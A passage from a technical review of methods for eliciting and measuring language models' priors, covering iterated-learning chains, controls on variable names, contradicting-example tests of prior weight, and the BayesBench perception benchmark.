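Akata and colleagues report that even after the correction, the models' answers fitted a squared exponential kernel better when its length scale was short, as if the models expected smooth functions that change direction often. The uncorrected scores are a reason for caution here too. On smooth functions, the 8-billion-parameter model's average log likelihood was −195 at a length scale of 1 and −6,390 at 8. Under a Gaussian, these scores correspond to misses of roughly 20 and 113 standard deviations, so a few extreme answers may dominate the averages, and even the better kernel describes the model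 badly. The decisive test would be to apply the corrected analysis to predictors with known length scales and see whether it recovers them.

### What further training changed

Akata and colleagues next tried to shift the models' expectations by training a small set of added parameters on one-input functions from the squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 8. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct outputs. In reinforcement learning, it produced several answers to each prompt, and training favoured those with smaller errors than the rest. The scores below are average log likelihoods under the training kernel after 2,000 steps.

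| Model size | Functions in the prompt | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion | Rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion | Smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion | Rough | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also moved the 8-billion-parameter model's errors on new functions towards the Gaussian process baseline. After supervised fine-tuning, however, the model's answers about rough functions fitted the training kernel less well than before. Akata and colleagues take this as a sign that supervised fine-tuning overfits to the kind of function used in training and that reinforcement learning generalises better.

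It is less clear that either method replaced the prior. A model will score better under every kernel if its answers merely become less erratic, and Akata and colleagues say this is the likely reason Llama-3.1-8B's scores improved under every kernel after training. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model improved at every length scale on smooth functions. After supervised fine-tuning on a length scale of 8, its answers still fitted a length scale of 1 far better than 8, scoring −28 against −3,830.

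### Feeding the answers back

The second method needs no list of candidate priors. It comes from research on how people learn functions and languages from one another. In one experiment, psychologists taught students a relation between the lengths of two bars and used each student's predictions as the training examples for the next student. The first student in each of 32 nine-student chains learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs, but 28 chains ended on a rising line, the relation that people find easiest to learn.

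Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that such a chain settles on the learners' prior if each learner draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior. Suppose that the hypotheses h at some point in the chain already follow the prior P(h). The data d that they generate then have overall probability P(d), and the next learner's hypotheses have probability

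Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

where both sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data add up to one. So once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. It reaches the prior because the starting data enter only once, whereas the prior affects every step.

The earlier observer gives a prior probability of 20 per cent to the biased coin, which lands heads three times in four. In a chain of learners who share this prior, each sees one flip, picks the biased or the fair coin at random according to its posterior, and flips that coin for the next learner. A learner picks the biased coin with a probability of 23 per cent if the previous learner picked it, and 19 per cent if the previous learner picked the fair one. In the long run, the chain picks the biased coin exactly 20 per cent of the time, which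 is the prior.

If the learners always chose the more probable coin instead, every learner would choose the fair one, because one flip could never raise the probability of the biased coin above 27 per cent. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the biased coin had zero prior probability. Griffiths and Kalish found that with such learners the outcome depends on both the prior and the amount of data passed along. Their proof for learners who sample also requires that all learners share one prior, that they know how the data are generated, and that the chain cannot get stuck.

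### Chains of prompts

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used GPT-4 in place of the learners. To recover its prior for men's lifespans, they gave it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew the age for the next question at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task at a temperature of 1, which keeps the model's choice of words random. They estimated that the chains settled within one to 11 steps.

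For lifespans, film earnings and four other everyday quantities, the peaks of GPT-4's prior distributions matched those from people. Those quantities are named, whereas a coin-flipping task is closer to bare numbers. In that task, GPT-4 saw the results of 10 flips and predicted the number of heads in 100. The next 10 flips came from a coin with the predicted rate of heads, and repeating these steps formed a chain. Most chains ended near 0 or 100 per cent heads, as in similar experiments with people.

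Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether a recovered prior predicts GPT-4's other answers. In one task, GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. The researchers put the recovered prior into Bayes' rule and compared the results with a new set of GPT-4's judgments. For proteins that switch the gene on, the typical error was 0.19, against 0.21 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally probable. For proteins that switch it off, the errors were 0.27 and 0.26. This is weak support, since the recovered prior did slightly better in one case and slightly worse in the other.

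The method depends even more on its assumptions when applied to the future. Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 a year in which AI reaches human level and asked when it would surpass people in all areas. They then drew the next year to give it uniformly at random between 2024 and its last answer. This chain gave a median of 2042, but the question doesn't imply that sampling rule, and a different rule could have led to a different median.

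### How a chain can produce a false prior

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that the coin result can arise without a prior. Suppose a model simply repeats the observed rate, so that it predicts 30 heads in 100 flips after seeing 3 in 10. The expected number of heads stays the same from step to step, but a chain that reaches 0 or 10 heads stays there. Chains that start with 3 heads therefore end at all heads 30 per cent of the time and at all tails 70 per cent of the time. The final distribution has two peaks, and its shape comes entirely from the procedure and the starting value.

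Cui and Yu propose starting the chains from different values and checking whether they end in the same distribution. They tried this with six models. GPT-4o-mini failed, and its results closely followed the formula for a model that repeats the observed rate. Chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around 50 per cent heads wherever they began, and those from Llama-3.1-70B settled on low rates. All six models passed on life expectancy.

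GPT-4o's results show that passing the check does not guarantee that a chain recovers what the model expects. Its coin chains nearly always ended at 100 per cent heads, wherever they started. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so chains could get stuck only at 100 per cent. Cui and Yu attribute the result to the procedure, not to a belief that coins always land heads.

A less obvious failure also passes the test. An observer might consider every rate of heads equally probable but always report the mean of its posterior instead of sampling from it. With 10 flips per step, its chains settle around 50 per cent wherever they start, with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the true prior. The prior would then appear to be worth 4.4 imaginary flips when it is really worth 2. Prompts that ask for a prediction encourage this kind of answer, which could have produced the bell-shaped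 results from the two Claude models.

### Stated priors and used priors

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, compared the priors a model states with the ones it uses. They described medical prediction tasks, such as diagnosing heart disease, to GPT-3.5-turbo and asked for its best guess of each variable's weight in a linear formula, with a standard deviation. They combined the answers to 100 wordings of each task into one stated prior. To find the prior in use, they asked the model to act as a linear formula and predict outputs for random inputs, without giving it any examples. They fitted a linear formula to its predictions and repeated the process many times to get a distribution of weights.

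The two priors differed on all five medical tasks. The differences ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary tract infections, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. The priors in use often centred near zero, as if the model had little information about which variables mattered. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model has the relevant knowledge but cannot apply it when predicting numbers. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and the gap may be smaller in current models.

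It is also possible to tell when the method has failed. After the model saw examples from the breast cancer and thyroid datasets, its outputs were no longer close to a straight line, so the fitted weights no longer described its behaviour. On the two medical tasks where the fit held, the model's updating was close to Bayesian for diabetes but not for heart disease.

### Choosing a method

The likelihood comparison suits tasks where an evaluator can list a few plausible priors, as with functions of bare numbers. It needs only one answer per prompt, without sampling from the model. The evaluator should first test the analysis on predictors with known priors, such as Gaussian processes or small transformers trained for the purpose, and check that it recovers those priors. The best candidate should also fit well in absolute terms. If answers typically lie ten standard deviations from its predictions,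 it is only the least bad candidate. The ranking is also suspect if it changes with the assumed variance.

A chain is more useful when nobody can list the candidates in advance, if the evaluator can turn each answer into new data by a rule that the prompt makes clear. For an unnamed function, the evaluator could show the model some input-output pairs, collect its outputs for new inputs, and use the resulting pairs in the next prompt, as in the experiment with students. The chains should start from very different functions. Repeating a single prompt many times also helps. If the examples leave real doubt but the answer hardly varies, the model is not sampling from a posterior, and the chain will not settle on its prior. Chains that stop moving, or gather at the edge of the possible range, are probably trapped.

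Asking the language model to state its prior takes the least effort, and Capstick and colleagues found that stated priors can improve a separate statistical model when data are scarce. But a stated prior may not match what the language model itself expects, so the evaluator has to test it against the model's predictions. A prior from any of the three methods should predict the model's answers to new prompts better than a deliberately vague prior does.

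## Measuring prior weight with examples that contradict what a model knows

If a prompt lists used cars whose prices fall as their mileage rises, the examples agree with the model's prior. An evaluator then cannot calculate the prior weight, because the formula divides by the distance between the measurement and the prior mean, which is zero when the two agree.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by removing the names or the pattern in the data, or by making the two conflict. Early experiments mostly removed one or the other.

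### Removing the names or the pattern

In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to predict used-car prices, US insurance costs and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programmes. Each prompt contained 10, 30 or 100 examples with one to three input variables. Some prompts gave the variables' real names, while others called them "Feature 1" and so on. Another set kept the real names but replaced the example outputs with random numbers.

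The models generally predicted better with names than without. The difference was large with 10 examples and had almost disappeared with 100. Predictions were worst when the outputs in the examples were random, and adding more of these examples made the errors larger, so the models were not ignoring the outputs. Nafar and colleagues conclude that in-context learning lies on a spectrum between retrieving knowledge and learning from the examples, and that more examples move a model towards learning.

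They measured the effect of names with a *Knowledge Effect Ratio*:

(error without names − error with names) / error without names

If names reduce an error from $4,000 to $3,000, the ratio is 25 per cent. But the ratio measures how much the names help, which can differ from how much they influence the answer. If names move an estimate from $1,000 too high to $1,000 too low, the ratio is zero even though the estimate has moved by $2,000. The ratio was near zero on the admissions data, which could mean that the models had no expectations about admissions or that their expectations didn't make their estimates more accurate.

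The random outputs conflict with the names but don't follow any alternative rule. An evaluator therefore can't calculate what a model would answer if it relied entirely on the examples, and without that reference point can't measure how much the examples influenced the model's actual answer.

Removing the names may not remove the prior either. On the car and insurance data, the models' predictions without names improved as Nafar and colleagues added variables, but the improvement did not match how informative each variable was. They suspect the models recognised the numbers from their training data. They did not find this effect in the admissions data, which they consider the least likely of the three datasets to have been in the training text.

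Siddiqui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating LLMs' Capabilities as Functional Approximators*, tried harder to hide the subject. They converted every variable to a number between 0 and 1, so that "education=PhD, age=33" became "1.0, 0.33", and removed the subject from the task description. For comparison, they wrote prompts that gave the variables in words and told the model to use its knowledge of the field. One task was to predict whether a person in the US had a high income. With 100 examples, GPT-4's accuracy was 62.6 per cent from the bare numbers and 79.4 per cent from the full descriptions. A small neural network reached 73.9 per cent with the same 100 examples and 82.0 per cent with 10,000.

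Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was weak at finding patterns in raw data and strong at using prior knowledge. Their test on ten simple functions, with 25 points each and no names, is consistent with this, since a small neural network had a lower error than GPT-4 on eight of them. However, the gap of 16.8 percentage points on the income data does not isolate the effect of prior knowledge, because the two kinds of prompt also presented the values differently and only one included an instruction to use what the model knew.

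### What a control has to keep fixed

According to Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, a control that tests whether knowledge improves predictions has to meet three requirements. It must remove the knowledge in question, preserve the rest of the input, and leave the model and the learning procedure unchanged. Shuffling the names fails the first requirement, because wrong names can do harm of their own. Comparing correct names with shuffled ones measures what Sheem and colleagues call *content sensitivity*. Comparing correct names with a matched anonymous prompt measures *predictive utility*. The two are related by

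correct − shuffled = (correct − anonymous) + (anonymous − shuffled)

where each word stands for the model's performance in that condition.

Sheem and colleagues reanalysed TabLLM, a system that gives rows of a table to a language model as text, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a credit dataset, the model scored 0.066 lower with shuffled column names than with the correct ones. But it scored 0.003 lower with correct names than with anonymous ones, so the whole gap came from the harm done by the wrong names. On a banking dataset, correct names raised the score by 0.089 over anonymous ones, but shuffled names raised it even more. Sheem and colleagues also examined 18 published claims that knowledge of this kind improves predictions, and found only one with a control that clearly met all three requirements.

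Ma and colleagues used both kinds of control on their 20 scientific datasets. With five examples, correct names raised the median R² by 0.343 over anonymous prompts. Names attached to the wrong columns raised it by only 0.046, and names from an unrelated field lowered it by 0.063. The anonymous prompts had a slightly different layout, so Ma and colleagues repeated the test with neutral codes for the columns in both conditions. Adding a definition of each input still raised the median R² by 0.305.

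The names therefore helped, and most of the benefit depended on matching them to the right values. But the correct names and the data supported the same relation, so the result does not show how a model would weigh one against the other.

### Examples that cannot reveal each input's role

To separate the two, Ma and colleagues wrote 25 tasks from textbook formulas with two inputs that share a unit but play different roles. One concerns how far a beam bends under a load:

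deflection = C / (width × depth³)

The constant C combines the load, the length of the beam and the stiffness of the material, which stay the same throughout a prompt. Ma and colleagues drew C at random for each set of examples and did not disclose it. The prompt described the beam and the load but gave no formula.

In all five examples, the width and depth were equal, so the formula becomes C/size⁴ and stays the same if the two labels are swapped. With C = 10⁸, a 100 mm by 100 mm beam bends by 1 mm, and a 200 mm by 200 mm beam bends by 0.0625 mm. The examples show how deflection falls with size, but not whether width or depth matters more.

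The model then had to predict the deflection for unequal inputs. A beam 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep bends by 0.125 mm, while one 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep bends by 0.5 mm. Confusing the roles of width and depth would swap these answers but fit the examples equally well.

Ma and colleagues presented each task with three sets of names. The original names matched the formula, the swapped names exchanged the labels "width" and "depth", and the anonymous names replaced them with "first geometric dimension" and "second geometric dimension". The prompts were otherwise identical, so the anonymous version meets Sheem and colleagues' requirements.

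This design needs formulas whose answer changes when the inputs are swapped, which rules out a product such as force times distance. The answers to the equal-input examples also have to vary, which rules out a simple ratio, because the ratio of two equal numbers is always 1. Ten of the tasks used power laws like the one for the beam, and the rest used linear, exponential, logarithmic, square-root and rational formulas.

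Each task had 20 sets of examples. Half listed the two inputs in the opposite order, so that any preference for the first or second column would cancel out. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all with extended reasoning switched off.

### The relation score

To summarise the answers, Ma and colleagues compared each prediction with the prediction for the same two values exchanged. Their *relation score* is

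T = log[ŷ(u, v) / ŷ(v, u)] / log[f(u, v) / f(v, u)]

where ŷ is the model's prediction and f is the formula with the original names. For the beam, exchanging 100 and 200 should change the deflection fourfold. If the model's prediction changes only twofold in the same direction, T is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5.

| Prediction for width 100, depth 200 | Prediction for width 200, depth 100 | T |
| --- | --- | --- |
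| 0.125 mm | 0.5 mm | 1 |
| 0.177 mm | 0.354 mm | 0.5 |
| 0.25 mm | 0.25 mm | 0 |
| 0.5 mm | 0.125 mm | −1 |

A T of 1 means the predictions follow the original roles exactly, and −1 means they follow the exchanged roles. T can fall outside this range if a model exaggerates the difference between the inputs. On a task about the height of a ball launched into the air, the median T was 1.65.

Because T is a ratio of logarithms of ratios, a model that makes every prediction ten times too large gets the same score as an accurate one. T therefore measures which role a model gives each input, not how accurate its predictions are. Ma and colleagues checked accuracy separately and found that 79.0 per cent of predictions were closer to the value implied by the names than to the value they would imply if exchanged. The typical deviation from the value implied by the names was 0.7 per cent for Gemini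 3 Flash and 56.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The predictions depended on the names. The median score was positive on all 25 tasks with the original names, negative on all 25 with the swapped names, and between 0.00 and 0.02 with anonymous names. Ma and colleagues also made 2,500 paired comparisons, using the same model and numbers within each pair. T was higher with the original names than with the swapped names in 92.1 per cent of the pairs, and changed from positive to negative in 68.6 per cent.

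### Adding examples that contradict the names

The examples in these prompts did not conflict with the names. To create a conflict, Ma and colleagues replaced one to five of the five examples in 12 of the tasks with examples whose two inputs were unequal and whose output followed the formula with the inputs swapped. For the beam with C = 10⁸, such an example might give a width of 120, a depth of 180 and a deflection of 0.32 mm, although the real formula gives 0.14 mm. A model that relies on its knowledge of beams should stay near T = 1, and one that relies on the examples should move towards −1.

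A high score in this test does not prove that the names had any influence, because the model may have failed to work out the pattern in the examples. Ma and colleagues therefore also gave the models the same examples with anonymous names. The prior weight compares the two scores:

prior weight = (T named − T anonymous) / (1 − T anonymous)

The prior weight is 0 if the names make no difference and 1 if the model ignores the examples. The calculation is the same as for a Gaussian measurement, with T anonymous in place of the measurement and 1 in place of the prior mean.

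After five contradicting examples, the median score across the five models was −0.24 with names and −0.86 without. The prior weight is the gap between these scores (0.62) divided by the distance from −0.86 to 1 (1.86), which is 0.33. After one contradicting example, the scores were 0.56 and 0.00, which gives a weight of 0.56. The prior counted for less as the evidence against it grew. Averaged over one to five contradicting examples, the weight was 0.43, but it ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash.

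Ma and colleagues also used the anonymous prompts to check the method. If the models had a hidden bias toward the original relation, supporting examples should move them further than contradicting ones, but five supporting examples moved the median score to 0.86 and five contradicting ones moved it to −0.86.

A similar control works outside numeric tasks. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, told 11 small open models that a familiar word had a new meaning, for example that "doctor" meant "forest", and then asked for a word related to "doctor". The control gave the same new meaning to a word with weaker associations, such as "class". In every model, the intended answer ("forest") had a smaller average lead over the usual associate ("hospital") when the redefined word was the familiar one.

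Wang also measured how strongly each model preferred the usual associate when the prompt redefined nothing. In three of the four kinds of redefinition, a stronger preference predicted more interference, but each extra unit of preference, in log odds, added only 0.15 to 0.20 units of interference. If the new definition simply added evidence to the prior, each extra unit of preference should have added about one unit.

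### Separating the prior from the response to evidence

A high prior weight can come from a weak response to the examples as well as from a strong prior. To separate the two, Ma and colleagues fitted a Bayesian observer that considers only the original relation and the exchanged one. If a is the observer's prior log odds for the original relation, and each contradicting example lowers the log odds by b, then after k such examples the original relation has a probability of

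π = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − kb)))

With anonymous names, a is zero. The observer averages the two relations' predictions on a logarithmic scale, weighting each by its relation's probability, so T equals 2π − 1.

An observer that initially gives the original relation a probability of 90 per cent has odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. If each contradicting example has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, five of them divide the odds by 7.6, to about 1.2 to 1. T is then 0.08 with names and −0.77 without, so the prior weight is 0.48. With the same prior but a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, the scores are 0.70 and −0.23, and the prior weight is 0.75.

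The prior weight alone cannot distinguish a firmer prior from a weaker response, but the two scores used to calculate it can. Under this model, the anonymous score gives b, and the named score then gives a. To test whether a and b stay the same as evidence accumulates, Ma and colleagues extended the prompts to 20 examples, with 0 to 20 of them contradicting the names, and fitted a and b to each model and task. They assumed that names affect a but not b. The table lists the fitted values and the prior weights from the five-example prompts. For the last column, they refitted the observer without the prompts that had 8, 12, 16 or 20 contradicting examples, then predicted T for those prompts.

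| Model | Prior weight | Fitted prior probability of the original relation | Fitted likelihood ratio per contradicting example | Average difference between actual and predicted T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.52 | −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.35 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.58 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.22 | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 1.07 | −0.40 |

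Separating the prior from the response to examples helps explain why GPT-5.2's prior weight was little more than half of Claude Opus 4.5's. The two models' fitted priors differed moderately, and GPT-5.2 also responded more strongly to each example.

The average predictions were close for every model except DeepSeek-V3.2, and the correlations between predicted and actual prior weights ranged from 0.87 to 0.997. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the correlation was −0.80, and the model moved towards the contradicting examples much faster than predicted. The assumption that names change only the prior also failed for this model. When Ma and colleagues allowed the response to evidence to differ between the two conditions, DeepSeek-V3.2's log likelihood ratio was 2.2 times as large with names as without. For the other four models, the estimated ratios ranged from 1.01 to 1.35, and none was clearly different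 from 1.

### How well the Bayesian account holds up

Ma and colleagues describe four of the five models as consistent with Bayesian updating. They also ran a goodness-of-fit test, which compares the observer's errors with those expected from noise alone. It did not reject the observer for any model, including DeepSeek-V3.2, which failed the prediction test. Because the goodness-of-fit test missed a failure of this size, its results are only weak evidence that the observer describes the other four models.

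The high correlations are also limited evidence that the observer fits well, because each compares only four points on a curve that falls towards zero, and many other declining curves would match those points about as well. The errors on individual tasks are more informative. The root-mean-square error in T, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.26 for GPT-5.2, 0.52 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5. The observer therefore predicts the average across tasks much better than it predicts single tasks. This is partly because scores on some tasks stayed near 1 throughout the first five contradicting examples, so the fit had little information about how strong the prior was.

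The fit does not show that the models changed their predictions by the right amount, either. The contradicting examples contain no noise. In the beam example, the original relation gives 0.14 mm and the prompt gives 0.32 mm, exactly what the exchanged relation predicts. An observer that considered only these two relations and trusted the data would switch after one such example. The fitted likelihood ratios of 1.07 to 1.58 are far smaller than that observer would use, and Ma and colleagues chose them to match the answers. Comparing the models with the fitted observer can therefore show that evidence accumulates roughly as Bayes' rule describes, but evaluators need to know the likelihood ratio in advance to judge the size of each step.

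The scores are also medians, which can hide very different strategies. After four contradicting examples with names, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash still followed the names, with scores of 0.42 and 0.34, while the other three models scored between −0.10 and 0.00. The median across all the models was 0.00, which on its own looks like an even compromise.

The same can happen within one model. A median near zero could come from a model that blends the two relations in every answer, as the Bayesian observer assumes, or from one that follows the names in about half of the prompts and the examples in the rest. For the beam, a blended answer of 0.25 mm is wrong by a factor of two whichever relation is right, while a model that switches is sometimes exactly right and otherwise wrong by a factor of four.

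Models also appear to switch in other tasks. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning (2025)*, small models classified the sentiment of film reviews after seeing examples with inverted labels. About half of their answers matched the inverted labels. Each answer had to be positive or negative, so the models could not have been blending the two.

*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of GPT-5.2, which Ma and colleagues also tested. On economics problems with ten examples, the model derived the answer from a known formula in 80 per cent of trials, fitted a pattern to the examples in 2 per cent and combined the two in 18 per cent. GPT-5.2 may behave differently when it answers without written reasoning, but the result is a good reason to look at the full distribution of scores, not just the median.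 It would also help to sample several answers to each prompt, since Ma and colleagues collected only one.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of model. Across the 12 tasks, the prior weight ranged from 0.17 for a formula about bending and twisting a shaft to 1.00 for the strength of soil. The 1.00 is a median across models, and individual models differed on the soil task. When the soil prompts had 20 examples, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the names however many examples contradicted them, while Qwen3.5-397B's scores stayed near zero.

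A model's prior weight is also a poor guide to how much it gains from names on other tasks. On the 20 scientific datasets, names raised DeepSeek-V3.2's median R² by 0.28 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 0.33, although their prior weights in the controlled tasks were 0.04 and 0.81. The weight therefore describes a model's behavior on a particular set of tasks, and separate tests are needed to find out whether it predicts anything about other kinds of judgment.

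The weights describe answers given without extended reasoning. On the scientific datasets, extended reasoning made little difference to accuracy. With names and five examples, it improved accuracy in 49 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset. It might have a different effect on the controlled tasks, because a model that writes out its reasoning can recall the beam formula, calculate the expected output for each example and detect that the inputs seem to have swapped roles.

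### When a high prior weight helps and when it harms

A strong prior helps when the examples don't determine the answer. When all 20 examples had equal inputs, Gemini 3 Flash's predictions had a typical error of 17 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. But when the examples contradict what the model knows, a strong prior makes it slower to adjust to them. Ma and colleagues suggest that a model with a smaller prior weight may suit research where new observations are likely to differ from established knowledge.

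The benefit also depends on how accurate the prior is. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 60 problems from five sciences that required working out hidden quantities and applying a textbook formula. They compared its accuracy with no examples and with ten examples generated using the correct formula. The examples lowered its accuracy from 88 to 73 per cent in economics but raised it from 55 to 69 per cent in geoscience. Three other models showed gains and losses in the same two fields.

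In both fields, the share of trials in which GPT-5.2 relied only on its knowledge fell by about 20 percentage points. In economics it usually applied that knowledge correctly, and the approaches it used instead succeeded only about half the time. In geoscience its knowledge was less reliable. On a problem about sediment settling in water, for example, GPT-5.2 recalled the right law but subtracted a change in depth that it should have added, and the examples led it to the right number.

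Ma and colleagues suggest that this displacement of knowledge is consistent with Bayesian updating, because a prior counts for less as examples accumulate. That could explain the geoscience result, where the examples corrected a mistaken expectation, but not the economics result. An ideal observer that already knows the correct formula should become more confident in it after seeing examples that follow it, and should not become less accurate. A lower prior weight can therefore mean that a model has changed its method rather than updated its beliefs.

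The tasks with contradicting examples also have no clearly correct prior weight. If someone swapped the column headings "width" and "depth", the examples are correct and the model should follow them, but if someone miscalculated the deflections, it should follow the names. The prompts don't indicate how likely either mistake is, so an evaluator would have to specify how reliable the examples are before calling Gemini 3 Flash's weight of 0.81 or DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.04 too high or too low.

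## Varying how reliable the evidence is

The experiments with contradicting examples did not establish whether a model gave its prior the right weight. Even without knowing the right weight, an evaluator can make the evidence noisier and check whether the model relies more on its prior. A Bayesian observer would do so, whatever weight it gave the prior at the start.

### Why estimates drift towards the middle

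The method comes from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical quantities. In a typical experiment, a person sees a series of lengths, or hears a series of durations, and estimates each one. People tend to overestimate the smallest values and underestimate the largest, so their estimates shift towards the middle of the range.

Moving estimates towards the mean can make them more accurate. Suppose a person estimates lengths that have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and their perception of each length has an error with the same standard deviation. If they report exactly what they perceive, their typical error is 10, but moving every estimate halfway towards 50 reduces it to about 7.

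The drift depends on the other lengths in the series, so experimenters often use sessions with overlapping ranges. If lengths average 0.25 in one session and 0.6 in another, an observer with a prior weight of 0.2 estimates a length of 0.4 as 0.37 in the first session and 0.44 in the second. An observer with a fixed bias would give the same estimate in both.

### BayesBench

Ma, Wang and Fountas turned this method into a test for language models called BayesBench. Its four tasks are locating a marker on a line, estimating the ratio of two lines' lengths, estimating the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and estimating how long a conversation lasted from its transcript. For the first three, the models received text, an image or both. In the text version, a line was a row of typed characters.

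The nine models included GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick, all well behind current models. Each task had three sessions with overlapping ranges. Every prompt also contained some of the session's earlier trials and the model's answers to them, so a model could learn the range as a person would.

Besides the straight-line model and the static Bayesian observer, Ma, Wang and Fountas fitted a Kalman filter to the answers. This is a standard method for tracking a quantity that changes over time. It replaces the fixed prior with a running estimate and updates it at every trial:

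gain = P / (P + r)

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (measurement − old estimate)

P is the variance of the running estimate and r is the variance of the measurement noise. Each update multiplies P by (1 − gain), and the filter then adds a fixed amount to allow for change in the quantity being estimated. With P = 0.01 and r = 0.03, the gain is 0.25. If the running estimate is 0.30 and the next two measurements are both 0.50, the first update reduces P to 0.0075, and adding a fixed 0.0025 restores it to 0.01. The gain therefore stays at 0.25, and the two answers are 0.35 and about 0.39. The same measurement gets different answers because the second update starts from a running estimate of 0.35 instead of 0.30.

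The Bayesian observers generally fitted the more accurate language models better, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as an exception. However, the static Bayesian observer predicts the same line as the straight-line model, so any advantage for the Bayesian family must come mainly from the influence of earlier trials. A language model that drifts towards numbers it has recently processed would also show that influence, without weighing anything by its reliability.

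### Combining two sources

When a model receives both text and an image, an evaluator can measure how reliable each one is by testing the model on it alone. The best weighted average of two independent, unbiased estimates weights each in proportion to its precision, just as when combining a prior with a measurement.

If the text gives an estimate of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the image gives 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the precisions are 400 and 100. The text gets a weight of 0.8, and the answer is 0.44. Blurring the image until its standard deviation is 0.20 raises the text's weight to 0.94 and moves the answer to 0.41.

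Psychologists first proposed that when two senses conflict, one dominates the other, as Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) recount in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. Later experiments degraded what people could see, and the dominant sense sometimes changed. Weighting each sense by its reliability explains both results, although some people also gave vision more weight than its reliability justified.

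GPT-5 Mini departed from the rule most clearly on the path task. Its error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from always answering with the middle of the range. If the errors were unbiased and independent, the image should have received about 0.25% of the weight, 1/400 as much as the text. But the image still influenced GPT-5 Mini's answers when the model was given both, and the model could have done better by ignoring the image. Testing accuracy on text alone would not have revealed this problem.

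GPT-5 Mini's text score was nearly perfect because Ma, Wang and Fountas could not switch off its reasoning completely, and a model that reasons can calculate the distance from a written description of the path. The result therefore shows that the model failed to favor a calculation over a poor image, which may differ from failing to weigh two noisy impressions.

Llama-4 Maverick had the opposite result, with smaller errors than the weighted average predicted. This is possible because the rule is optimal only among weighted averages. A model might, for instance, use the text to interpret an unclear part of the image.

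One of the benchmark's two reference rules is also questionable. It has no access to the correct answers, so it estimates reliability from how much the model's answers vary. It would rate a model that answered 0.5 for every image as perfectly reliable, because those answers don't vary. The other rule avoids this problem by using the model's errors.

### Testing the consistency score

Ma, Wang and Fountas made five changes to each of the three image tasks, and each change should raise the prior weight. They blurred the images by a constant amount, blurred them increasingly over the session, gave the model a longer history of trials, stated the range of recent values, and told the model that the data were noisy and that it should behave like a Bayesian observer. For each change, the *Bayesian Consistency Score* adds one point if the fitted weight rises or stays the same and subtracts one if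 it falls. A change scores zero if the weight ends above 0.9, because the model is then almost ignoring the stimulus. The maximum score is 5 per task and 15 overall.

| Model | Line ratio | Marker location | Path distance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
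| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The fractions presumably come from averaging over the 30 resamplings of the data that Ma, Wang and Fountas used to estimate uncertainty.

GPT-5 Mini has the highest total score even though it combined text and images poorly. This is possible because the score counts only the direction of a change, not its size. A model that should raise its prior weight from 0.2 to 0.8 gets full credit for raising it to 0.21. Ma, Wang and Fountas ignored size because the right amount of change depends on how well each model perceives the stimulus.

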